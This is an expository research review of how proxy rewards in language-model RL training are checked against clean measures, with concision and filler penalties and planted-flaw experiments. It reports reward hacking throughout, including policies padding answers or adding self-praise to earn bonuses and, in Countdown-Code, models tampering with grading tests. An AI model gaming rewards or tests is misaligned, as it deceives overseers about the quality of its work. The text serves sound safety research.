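# Measuring the gap between a proxy reward and what people want: clean measures, concision penalties and filler detection

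## Proxy rewards and the measures used to check them

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it to answer questions usefully. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score that training is meant to raise is called the proxy reward. It is a proxy because nobody has a formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use a quantity that is easier to measure.

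A proxy reward can rise because answers are improving or because the policy has learned to produce something the score overvalues. To tell which, researchers rate the same answers with a clean measure, a second score that they keep out of training and hope is closer to what people want.

### Where the score comes from

The classic source is human comparison. An annotator reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out how developers turn such choices into a score. They build a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, ties those numbers to choices:

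$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that annotators will choose each one half the time. If response A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A reward model's scale therefore has no natural zero, which matters when subtracting one kind of score from another.

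Comparisons also don't record why the winning answer won. If annotators tend to pick fuller answers, and fuller answers tend to be longer, a reward model can fit many of their choices using length alone. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) lists answer length and text style among the features that reward models can pick up in this way.

A newer source of proxy rewards is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading the response to a given prompt. An LLM judge, a language model that grades responses, checks the response against the list, and its verdicts are combined into one number. One rubric that Lambert reprints is for a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its ten criteria are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are looser principles, such as avoiding "unnecessary or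 irrelevant details". In a template for science questions, essential facts can carry a weight of up to 5 and common mistakes a weight of −1 or −2. Conciseness is only an optional item, for questions where brevity is valued. A rubric can therefore penalize padding only if its writer included a criterion for it.

### How training and selection use the score

*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, is a common way to turn scores into updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt (64 in that work), the proxy scores each one, and the algorithm compares every response with its group:

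$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes the words of a response more likely when its advantage, $A_i$, is positive and less likely when $A_i$ is negative.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the library opens on Sunday, and the policy samples four answers. Three of them read "Yes, from noon to five." The fourth gives the same hours but also praises the question, calls libraries a valuable community resource and offers further help. An LLM judge that slightly favors thoroughness gives the plain answers 0.50 each and the padded one 0.52. The group mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so the padded answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the judge had given the padded answer 1.00, its advantage would still have been 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead. A very small bias in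 the judge can therefore cause a large update whenever the answers are otherwise equally good.

The update rule can lengthen answers even when the reward does not favour length. *OR Else* (2026) describes a corrected variant, Dr. GRPO, whose developers identified an optimization bias that can favour longer responses. Standard GRPO averages the update over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each response, so each token in a long response carries less weight, and a poor answer is penalized less per token if it is long. An increase in length during training is therefore weak evidence on its own that the reward favours length.

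Best-of-n selection uses the proxy reward without training the model. The model writes n answers, the proxy ranks them, and the user sees the top one. Users therefore see more of whatever the proxy scores highly, and a larger n makes a rare flaw in the proxy more likely to affect which answer is chosen.

Researchers measure the size of such shifts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

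$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

KL divergence measures how much more probable the new policy's answers to a prompt are, on average, under that policy than under the starting model, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two behave identically. Developers often penalize it during training to keep the policy near its starting point. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 for the best of 16, a bound that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) takes from Beirami and colleagues. The gold reward model experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) track quality against KL divergence. However, it measures only how far the policy has moved. Wahi points out that a policy can move far while the proxy stays accurate, or move very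 little and find an exploit close to the starting model.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

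Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress and is a loss.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each room equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores only the kitchen, the robot cannot raise its score by switching to a result the owner likes less, so the proxy is unhackable. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but the conditions are strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the comparison covers every policy that acts with some randomness, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Language models sample their words at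 random, so nearly any imperfect score for them is hackable in principle. The theorem does not establish whether a given training run will find a policy that exploits the flaw.

Experimenters therefore use a looser definition of reward hacking as behaviour that raises the proxy reward while giving people the same amount of what they want, or less. Including cases where the amount stays the same matters for padding, because the long answer about the library is correct and harms nobody, but scores higher without being more useful.

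### Why nobody trains on the real thing

Asking people to judge every answer during training would be expensive and slow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes true human preferences as "expensive, noisy, and hard to observe". Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgement, as of 2026, at about a dollar and sometimes above ten, compared with less than a cent for one from an AI model. The *DeepSeekMath* run used roughly 144,000 questions with 64 answers to each. At a dollar per judgement, having people judge every answer once would cost over nine million dollars, and training would have to wait for them to finish.

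Spending more on human labels would not settle the matter, because an annotator paid to compare answers in a controlled setting can want different things from a user with a real question. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove a bias that every label shares, and an optimizer can exploit that bias.

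### Four forms of clean measure

A measure is clean mainly because the policy is not trained to score well on it. It needs no special technology. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do largely the same job, since both take in a text and return a score for its quality. If a developer starts to train on a clean measure, it becomes a proxy. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Papers also call the clean measure the gold, true or reference reward. Four forms are in use.

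One way to get a clean measure is to add a flaw to a proxy reward on purpose and keep the original score for comparison. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) train on an LLM judge's score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as an answer that praises itself. The score without the bonus is the clean measure, in the strict sense that the experimenters know exactly how the two scores differ. But it keeps the judge's existing biases, and they call it only an "operational reference" for quality. If the judge already favours long answers, both scores rise as answers grow.

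One way to check a proxy reward is to compare it with a stronger judge. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) uses a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label the feedback data, then trains proxies from models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The large model counts as gold because the proxies are trained to imitate it. Outside such a setup, the reasons to trust a stronger judge are that it is more capable and that the policy never trained against it, but a more capable model isn't always a more accurate judge. Gehrmann tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on hard English-to-Chinese comparisons, and it picked the better translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. Judges can also share mistakes. When Gehrmann had two reasoning models decide whether summaries were faithful to their articles, the models agreed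 with each other 89% of the time, while human raters had agreed only 73% of the time. A dedicated metric trained on human ratings still did better than either model, so the models' close agreement didn't show that they were accurate.

A multi-term score combines separate parts, typically task quality, a concision term that lowers the score for length beyond what the task needs, and a term for filler, meaning text that adds nothing the question calls for. The score is clean with respect to padding because padding lowers it. However, researchers choose the weights themselves, and the score doesn't measure anything without a term. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a training run in which a length penalty shortened the answers, but the policy shifted toward expressing more confidence, which the reward also favoured. A score made of quality, length and filler could easily miss that change.

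Human ratings come closest to measuring what people want, and the training has not shaped them. They are also scarce, so in practice people rate a sample of answers at a few points in a training run. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone evaluating them quickly. Human ratings can therefore carry some of the bias they are supposed to expose.

### The proxy gap

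With both scores in hand, the comparison is a subtraction. For N responses $y_i$ to prompts $x_i$, all drawn from the same policy,

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[r_{\text{proxy}}(x_i, y_i) - r_{\text{clean}}(x_i, y_i)\right]$$

This is the proxy gap. Wang, Hao and colleagues compute it at each training step, and their setup gives it an unusually plain meaning. Their bonus is worth 0.5 and goes to every response that shows the planted feature, so the gap is simply 0.5 times the share of such responses. A gap of 0.25 means that half of the responses have it. (The sign varies in the literature: the survey by Wang and colleagues defines the gap as true reward minus proxy.)

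The gap is the proxy score minus the clean measure, so both must be on a common scale, and a reward model fitted to comparisons does not come with one. A proxy that equals the clean measure plus a constant always has a gap, yet it ranks every answer correctly. Wahi suggests also reporting the two averages and how much the gap has changed from the starting model. The change separates a mismatch that was there from the beginning from one that training enlarged. The averages show whether the answers got better or worse, which the gap alone does not. If the proxy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the clean measure falls from 0.55 to 0.50, the gap grows by 0.25. It would grow by the same amount if the proxy rose by 0.35 and the clean measure by 0.10, even though the answers improved. Even a well-scaled gap is limited evidence, because any flaw in the clean measure also affects the gap.

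### Why length and filler became the usual test case

One reason is that a short program can easily count words and find stock phrases and repetition, but it takes an expert to decide whether an answer is subtly misleading.

The other reason is that length bias is known to exist. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists verbosity as a typical surface exploit. Lambert reports that length bias became so common that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic tests of chat models, both added a correction for it. He also shows two explanations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, written by models from the same family before and after preference training. The earlier one is four paragraphs of prose. The later one is considerably longer but conveys similar information, using numbered points with bold labels followed by lists of applications and challenges.

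But longer answers are sometimes better. Starling Beta, a chat model from March 2024, also wrote longer answers after this kind of training, and it rose ten places on Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Lambert judges that the extra length helped the people rating it. Counting words is not enough to distinguish this case from the library answer.

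## How to build a score from quality, concision and filler terms

A multi-term score starts with a term for task quality. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. For open questions, researchers usually take the weighted share of rubric criteria that a response meets:

$$\text{Rec}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this quantity recall, the search-engine term for the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Extra text can raise recall by meeting another criterion, and few criteria forbid anything. In RubricHub, a collection of rubrics that many training projects use, about 90% of the criteria require something to be present and about 9% require something to be absent. Padding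 an answer is therefore unlikely to lower the score, so concision and filler terms add a penalty for it.

Researchers have written most of these terms for training rewards. A term that stays out of training still overrates the same kinds of answer.

### Concision terms

The oldest design subtracts a fixed cost for every token. If q is quality, L is length in tokens and β is the cost of one token, then

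$$\text{score} = q - \beta L$$

DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow (2022) is an early example. Its training reward added scores for human preference and following rules, then subtracted a fixed amount per token.

This design undervalues long answers to questions that need them. Suppose β is 0.001 and someone asks which common medicines interact with a blood thinner. A complete answer has quality 0.9 and takes 300 tokens, so it scores 0.60. An answer that names only the best-known interaction has quality 0.7 and takes 50 tokens, so it scores 0.65. The length penalty also gives the shortest of several equally wrong answers the highest score. In GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, a group of equally wrong answers would produce an update that depends only on length.

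A more lenient design charges only for tokens beyond a budget B:

$$\text{score} = q - \beta \max(0, L - B)$$

With a budget of 300 tokens, the complete answer about blood thinners is not penalized, but neither is padding that fits within the budget. The chatbot that praises the question and the value of libraries before giving Sunday's opening hours stays far below 300 tokens, so it avoids the penalty too. A single budget for all prompts is too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones. Designers can instead set each prompt's budget to the length of a reference answer, but then a padded reference permits padding, and a correct answer that uses a longer method than the reference is penalized.

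Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, use a reference in a different way. They scrambled four-character idioms in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and asked models to restore the order and explain the meaning in one line. Models often wrote far too much, which covers more of the keywords in a reference explanation. To counter this, the benchmark includes an information density score:

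$$S_{\text{Info}} = \text{BP} \times P_{\text{ROUGE}}$$

ROUGE precision is the share of the model's wording that also occurs in the reference. BP is a brevity factor that lowers the score of an explanation longer than the reference. Suppose BP is the reference length divided by the explanation's length, and the reference has ten words. A ten-word explanation that shares six words with it scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. A twenty-word explanation that shares eight words scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The longer explanation covers more of the reference but scores lower, because its extra words reduce both the precision and the brevity factor.

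The product overrates fragments. One word copied from the reference has perfect precision and no length penalty, so it scores 1, while a correct explanation in different words can score close to 0. Information density can also fall as accuracy rises. Prompting Gemini-2.5-Flash to reason step by step raised the share of idioms it restored from 30% to 42% but lowered its density from 0.54 to 0.25. The same change improved both measures for DeepSeek-V3.2. Kang and colleagues report density and accuracy separately, so readers can see such cases, which a single total would hide.

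The last design counts concision only when the answer is correct. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply it to competition mathematics. They first define a concision score from length alone,

$$S_{\text{conc}} = 1 - 0.5 \cdot \frac{L}{16{,}384 + L}$$

and then multiply it by correctness, which is 1 or 0. A correct solution of 1,000 tokens scores 0.97 and one of 16,384 tokens scores 0.75. No correct solution falls below 0.5, however long it is, and every wrong solution scores 0. A short wrong answer can therefore never beat a long correct one.

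Among correct answers, though, the shortest still scores highest. A bare final number, even a lucky guess, scores higher than a proof or a derivation that a student could follow. Wrong answers all score 0 whatever their length, so the term does nothing to discourage long ones. The term also depends on a reliable test of correctness. For open questions, an LLM judge would have to provide that test, and each of its mistakes would wrongly apply or withhold the whole concision term.

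The constant 16,384 suits long mathematical reasoning but is too large for chat. If padding doubles an answer from 200 tokens to 400, the score falls by only 0.006. With a constant of 200, it would fall from 0.75 to 0.67.

### Phrase lists with a free quota

Since length alone cannot separate padding from useful detail, filler detectors examine the content. The cheapest kind counts phrases from a fixed list.

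*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses such a list in training a model to write detailed image descriptions. A model can avoid factual errors in this task by never committing itself, for instance by calling a red car "red or orange". The list therefore targets hedges: words of doubt such as "possibly" and "seems", approximations such as "roughly", alternatives joined by "or", and admissions such as "hard to tell". The reward R then shrinks with every match beyond a free quota:

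$$R \leftarrow R \cdot e^{-0.1 \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})}, \qquad n_{\text{free}} = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{words}}{90} \right\rfloor$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of matches. The quota allows one hedge per 90 words without penalty, because a long, detailed caption has more places where honest doubt is likely. Each match above the quota multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 200-word caption with five hedges has a quota of two, so the other three reduce the reward to 74% of its original value.

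In a comparison of training runs, captions had 0.89 matches per 100 words with the penalty and 1.75 without it. This drop may overstate the improvement, because the count uses the same list as the penalty. It would be just as large if the model had switched to hedges that are not on the list, a possibility that *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges. The average number of false claims per caption hardly changed, at 1.52 with the penalty and 1.60 without.

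The quota also creates a small incentive to pad. A 170-word caption with three hedges is allowed only one, so it has two too many and keeps 82% of its reward. Adding any ten words brings it to 180 words and raises the quota to two hedges, so the caption keeps 90%.

A list of stock phrases, such as "great question" and "I hope this helps", can work in the same way for general filler. It will wrongly flag useful sentences that contain a listed phrase, such as "It is important to note that this drug is dangerous with alcohol", which gives a warning the reader needs. Single words cause more false alarms. For example, a simple search for "around" in the sense of "approximately" also matches "they sat around a table". The list will miss paraphrases, such as "what a thoughtful thing to ask" instead of "great question".

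A phrase list also misses repetition if the repeated text is ordinary prose. Ryu and colleagues print an answer to someone who asked whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine would help. The answer ends by wishing the reader well, starts again under a new heading, ends the same way, and then starts again. A phrase list would catch the farewells but not the four separate recommendations of the same antihistamine, cetirizine.

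### LLM judges that rate the whole answer

An LLM judge can recognize a compliment or a repeated recommendation in any wording. A designer can ask it to rate, from 0 to 1, how closely an answer follows a template or how many artifacts it contains, such as empty headings or a stray signature. The designer then multiplies that rating by a weight and subtracts the result from the score.

Jang and colleagues use a judge of this type for mathematical solutions. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters gives each solution a penalty of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1 for unnecessary dead ends, and the efficiency score is 1 minus the penalty. Because there are only four levels, removing one useless sentence often doesn't change the score. Ryu and colleagues wrote a judge prompt that rates answers to open questions from 1 to 7. The prompt describes a 1 as extensive repetition or padding, a 4 as an answer that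 could lose several parts without harm, and a 7 as an answer in which every part is needed. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The descriptions help different judges, or the same judge on different days, interpret the middle of the scale the same way.

A judge's false alarms often involve text that resembles waste but does useful work. In mathematics, checking an answer looks much like going over old ground. Jang and colleagues trained one model to score well on efficiency and another to score well on verification, meaning that the solution checks its result:

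| Model | Efficiency | Verification | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 71% |
| Trained for efficiency | 0.78 | 0.50 | 63% |
| Trained for verification | 0.56 | 0.79 | 74% |

The model that took fewer detours also checked its work less and made more mistakes. A clean measure with an efficiency term might therefore lower a policy's score when it learns to check its work.

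A whole-answer rating also does not identify the sentences that lowered it, so a researcher who doubts the rating has little to inspect.

### Necessity, sentence by sentence

Ryu and colleagues use the rubric to decide which sentences an answer needs. An LLM first splits the response into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and purely transitional phrases. A grader then decides which criteria the response meets and, for each one, lists the units it based that verdict on.

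Each of these criteria has one point of credit, which its units share equally. If $m_{ji}$ is 1 when unit i contributes to criterion j and 0 otherwise, and $K_j$ is the number of units that contribute to it, then

$$a_{ji} = \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j a_{ji}$$

where $a_{ji}$ is the credit that unit i gets from criterion j, and $c_i$ is its total. The grader next chooses a threshold τ for the whole answer. A unit is necessary ($N_i = 1$) if its total credit is at least τ. The threshold varies between answers because some questions call for lists, and a list properly spreads one criterion over many sentences. A separate check marks each unit as factually correct ($C_i = 1$) or not, and a unit with any error in it fails. Precision is the share of the n units that pass both tests:

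$$\text{Prec}(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i$$

Suppose four sentences of the answer about coughing recommend cetirizine, and one criterion requires a suitable medicine. Each sentence gets 0.25 credit. If one of them is also the only sentence to meet a criterion about side effects, its total rises to 1.25. With a threshold of 0.5, it is the only one of the four that counts as necessary.

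When the four sentences are plain copies, each has an equal share of 0.25, so any threshold keeps all four or rejects all four, including the one that made the point first. The grader's instructions therefore add a step in which it compares the sentences that passed the threshold and removes any that repeat an earlier one.

To test the method, Ryu and colleagues took 40 medical answers with 723 units in total and deleted units one by one, starting with the 51% that the method had marked as unnecessary. Recall stayed almost level until about 40% of all units were deleted. When they instead asked an LLM directly which units were necessary and deleted the rest first, recall started to fall earlier. The result supports the credit method over the direct question, but the test is partly circular. Recall comes from the same rubric that defined necessity, so the test shows that the deleted units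 were not needed to satisfy the rubric, though a patient might have needed some of them.

Judging necessity directly is hard for LLMs in general. On another test, with 40 answers, the grader's verdicts on necessity correlated at 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness and 0.76 for choosing the threshold. The credit method therefore replaces a judgement on which models agree only moderately with steps on which they agree more.

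The method's false alarms come mainly from gaps in the rubric. The threshold is always above zero, so the method never counts a sentence as necessary if it contributes to no criterion. If the rubric for the cough question does not mention blood pressure, a warning that decongestants can be unsafe for people with high blood pressure counts as filler, although it may be the most useful sentence in the answer.

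Precision misses some filler because of how it counts sentences. It excludes greetings and sign-offs before scoring, so an answer can open with a compliment, close with three offers of help and still have a precision of 1. A phrase list would easily catch these. Precision also misses padding inside a necessary sentence. If five of an answer's twelve sentences are necessary, its precision is 5/12, or 0.417. Joining two of the unnecessary sentences with "and" raises that to 5/11, or 0.455, without shortening the text.

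### Claims that are true but irrelevant

Some filler is hard to catch because it is accurate. Factuality scores usually split an answer into claims and check each one for evidence, but many do not check whether a claim is relevant to the question.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined five methods for training models to be more accurate. One of them, FactGRPO, uses this reward:

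$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_{\text{len}} \log(1+S) + \lambda_{\text{llm}} \cdot \text{judge}$$

S is the number of claims that the evidence supports, T is the total number of claims, and the judge rates relevance. The middle term rewards detail, but the released version of the method sets its weight to zero. The first term still rewards detail because of the 1 in its denominator. A biography with five claims, all true and relevant, scores 5/6, or 0.83, on the first term. Adding seven true claims about the history of the subject's home town raises that to 12/13, or 0.92.

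The relevance rating should cancel this advantage, but it contributed too little. Amatya and colleagues used an LLM to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant, and found that biographies with more true but irrelevant claims received a higher average reward. About two fifths of the long responses contained at least one such claim, regardless of training method (though the model trained with FAITH wrote answers too short to contain many).

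This is good evidence that the reward gives credit for irrelevant facts. The evidence that training made models produce more of them is much weaker. The relevance check removed an average of 1.1 supported claims per biography from the model trained with FactGRPO, and 1.4 from the untrained model. On general factual questions, the averages were 4.4 for the trained model and 4.0 for the untrained one. The retraining also used only a tenth of the original number of steps, and the reward stayed flat throughout, so this model had little opportunity to learn the exploit.

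The same relevance check can also detect filler. When irrelevant claims no longer counted as successes, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general questions. These drops probably overstate the amount of filler, because the LLM often removed relevant claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels, and found that the LLM was right about 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed. If the 55% rate held for every removed claim, a drop of 15 points would shrink to about eight.

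Earlier developers had run into the same difficulty. The factuality metric SAFE included a relevance check. The paper introducing VeriScore, a later metric, argued that this check threw out too many claims that deserved verification. As a result, VeriScore, which Amatya and colleagues had to supplement, gives credit for irrelevant claims.

### Combining the terms

A weighted sum is the easiest way to combine several terms into one number. It starts with quality and subtracts a length penalty and a filler rating, each multiplied by its own weight. The weights determine how much a gain in one term offsets a loss in another. For example, if a filler weight of 0.5 multiplies the share of filler sentences, cutting that share by 20 percentage points offsets a 0.1 loss in quality, no matter how poor the answer already is.

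Jang and colleagues compared two ways of combining rewards in training: weighted sums and a gate. All versions used correctness, a judge's rating of the reasoning, and the concision score. The weighted-sum versions put each reward on a common scale within a group of answers before adding them. The gated version set the reasoning and concision rewards to zero whenever the final answer was wrong.

| Training reward | Correct answers | Concision score |
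|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.1% | 0.785 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 55.9% | 0.886 |
| Weighted sum, correctness × 5 | 60.7% | 0.862 |
| Weighted sum, correctness × 25 | 70.0% | 0.810 |
| Gate, equal weights | 73.4% | 0.799 |

A concision score of 0.785 corresponds to a single answer of about 12,400 tokens, and 0.886 to one of about 4,900. With equal weights, the model wrote far less but lost 15 percentage points of accuracy. Even when correctness had 25 times the weight of each of the other terms, accuracy did not rise above its starting level. The gated version improved on the starting model in both columns, although it saved fewer tokens. Each row comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance, but a loss of 15 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

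One likely reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, correctness has no effect on the comparison, so the sum can still favour the shortest one. Under the gate, all of these answers score zero.

A gate suits a requirement that is either met or not. Recall comes in degrees, so a gate on it needs a cutoff, and an answer just below the cutoff loses everything. Ryu and colleagues avoid a cutoff by using the F-score, a weighted harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

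$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

This β gives more weight to recall as it increases, and it is unrelated to the per-token penalty. At β = 1, precision and recall count equally and the score is called F1. The score is zero if either precision or recall is zero.

Precision alone can favor a model whose answers contain very little. FAITH's biographies shrank to about one sentence, yet in the tests by Amatya and colleagues its precision after the relevance check was 0.37, against 0.28 for the untrained model. Its recall, measured as the number of supported claims relative to a target of 20, was 0.02, against 0.43 for the untrained model. F1 sensibly ranks the untrained model higher, at 0.33 against 0.04 for FAITH.

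A plain average of precision $P$ and recall $R$ always weights a gain in either one equally. Under F1, a small gain in precision is worth $(R/P)^2$ times an equal gain in recall, so a gain in the lower of the two counts for more. Ryu and colleagues trained one model on each score, and the model trained on the plain average had precision two points higher and recall six points lower than the model trained on F1.

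### Two answers to one question

Consider a question whose rubric has four criteria of equal weight. Answer A has five sentences, all of them necessary and correct, and meets three of the criteria. Its recall is 0.75 and its precision is 1. Answer B meets all four criteria but takes twelve sentences, of which five are necessary and correct and seven are filler. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 5/12, or 0.417. The F1 scores are

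$$F_1(A) = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.75} = 0.857, \qquad F_1(B) = \frac{2 \times 0.417 \times 1}{0.417 + 1} = 0.588$$

so A wins clearly. Now take a weighted sum, recall minus w times the filler share. Answer A has no filler and scores 0.75 for any w. Answer B scores $1 - \frac{7}{12}w$. B wins if

$$1 - \tfrac{7}{12}w > 0.75, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad w < \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

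Other reasonable rules disagree in the same way:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0.75 | 1.00 | B |
| Recall − 0.2 × filler share | 0.75 | 0.88 | B |
| Recall − 0.6 × filler share | 0.75 | 0.65 | A |
| Plain average of precision and recall | 0.88 | 0.71 | A |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.59 | A |
| F-score with β = 2 | 0.79 | 0.78 | A |
| Precision if all four criteria are met, otherwise 0 | 0.00 | 0.42 | B |
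| Precision if at least three criteria are met, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | A |

The F-score also requires choosing a weight, since β plays the same role as w. B scores higher than A only when β exceeds about 2.05. With a gate, the result depends on the cutoff.

These rules are all arithmetically sound, but they are based on different assumptions about how much a reader minds reading seven useless sentences to get one more useful point. That should depend on what the point is. Most people would probably take A, the shorter answer, if it left out only a pleasant detail, but they would probably take B and skim it if A left out the advice to seek emergency care when breathing becomes difficult. A rubric can reflect this by giving the emergency advice a weight of 3 and the other criteria a weight of 1 each. A's recall then drops to 0.5, and B wins the weighted sum for any w below 6/7, or about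 0.86. A still has the higher F1, 0.67 to 0.59.

Errors in the filler detector also move the boundary. Suppose two of B's seven "filler" sentences are correct, useful warnings that the rubric's writer did not think of. The true filler share is then 5/12, and with the original equal weights B wins for any w below 0.6. A designer who had chosen w = 0.5 would have picked the wrong answer by their own standard.

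A reader's choices can also be used to estimate w. A reader who accepts the rubric and the filler labels behaves as if w were below 3/7 when they prefer B and above 3/7 when they prefer A. Having the same reader choose between more pairs, with different amounts of filler and different omissions, would narrow the range of w for that reader, and a designer could then check whether other readers fall within it.

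## Experiments with a known flaw planted in the reward

When a proxy reward and a clean measure disagree, either one could be wrong. Researchers can remove that doubt by planting a known flaw in the reward and using the score without the flaw as the clean measure, so any difference between the two comes from the flaw.

If a task has a checkable answer, the clean measure can be exact. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) gives models a mathematical problem and access to the tests that grade their solution. Passing the tests is the proxy reward and mathematical correctness is the clean measure, so a model that tampers with the tests can earn the reward without solving the problem. Models could learn to tamper before reinforcement learning began, even if as few as 1% of their initial training examples showed it, and the tampering resurfaced during reinforcement learning.

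Open questions have no such test, so the clean measure has to come from an LLM judge.

### A bonus for a useless feature

Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) for this case. One LLM judge grades each answer against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer shows a planted feature. The proxy reward is

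$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where b is 1 if the second judge detects the feature and 0 if it does not, and α is the size of the bonus. In the main experiments α is 0.5, so the feature is worth as much as half the quality scale.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and GRPO did the training. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-27B, served as both judges. There were two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of medical questions with rubrics. On each set, Wang and colleagues ran four experiments, each with a different planted feature:

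- a lexical feature, meaning particular words (the "empower" family on VerInstruct, a "feel free" closing on HealthBench)
- a tone feature, meaning polite or reassuring closing phrases
- self-praise, such as a final note that the answer fully meets the request
- a format feature, meaning a rigid three-part structure

Most of these are filler that a phrase list or a judge would look for. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or levelled off. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that those features are so rare in answers to those tasks that the policy seldom produced one by chance, and that longer training would have changed the result, but they did not test this.

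A bonus for a closing phrase can make the rest of the answer worse because GRPO compares whole answers. The policy could write its best answer and add the phrase, but a weaker answer with the phrase can also outscore a better one without it. Suppose the clean judge gives one answer 0.8 and another 0.4, and only the second ends with self-praise. If the bonus raises the second answer's score to 0.9, the update makes everything in that answer more likely, including whatever made it weaker.

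### When hacking begins

Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking from two measurements at each training step t. G(t) is the proxy gap. M(t) is the percentage of high-scoring answers that show the feature, where high-scoring means a proxy reward of at least 0.99. For M(t), a pattern matcher written for that run finds the feature, rather than the judge that awards the bonus. After averaging each measurement over five neighbouring steps, they take the onset to be

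$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : \tilde{G}(t) \ge g \ \text{ and } \ \tilde{M}(t) \ge m\}$$

where the tildes mark the averaged values. No single choice of thresholds is obviously right, so they try three values of g (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four values of m (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They report the step that the twelve combinations produce most often, and the earliest and latest steps as a range. With α at 0.5, the three gap thresholds mean that 16%, 20% or 24% of all answers have earned the bonus.

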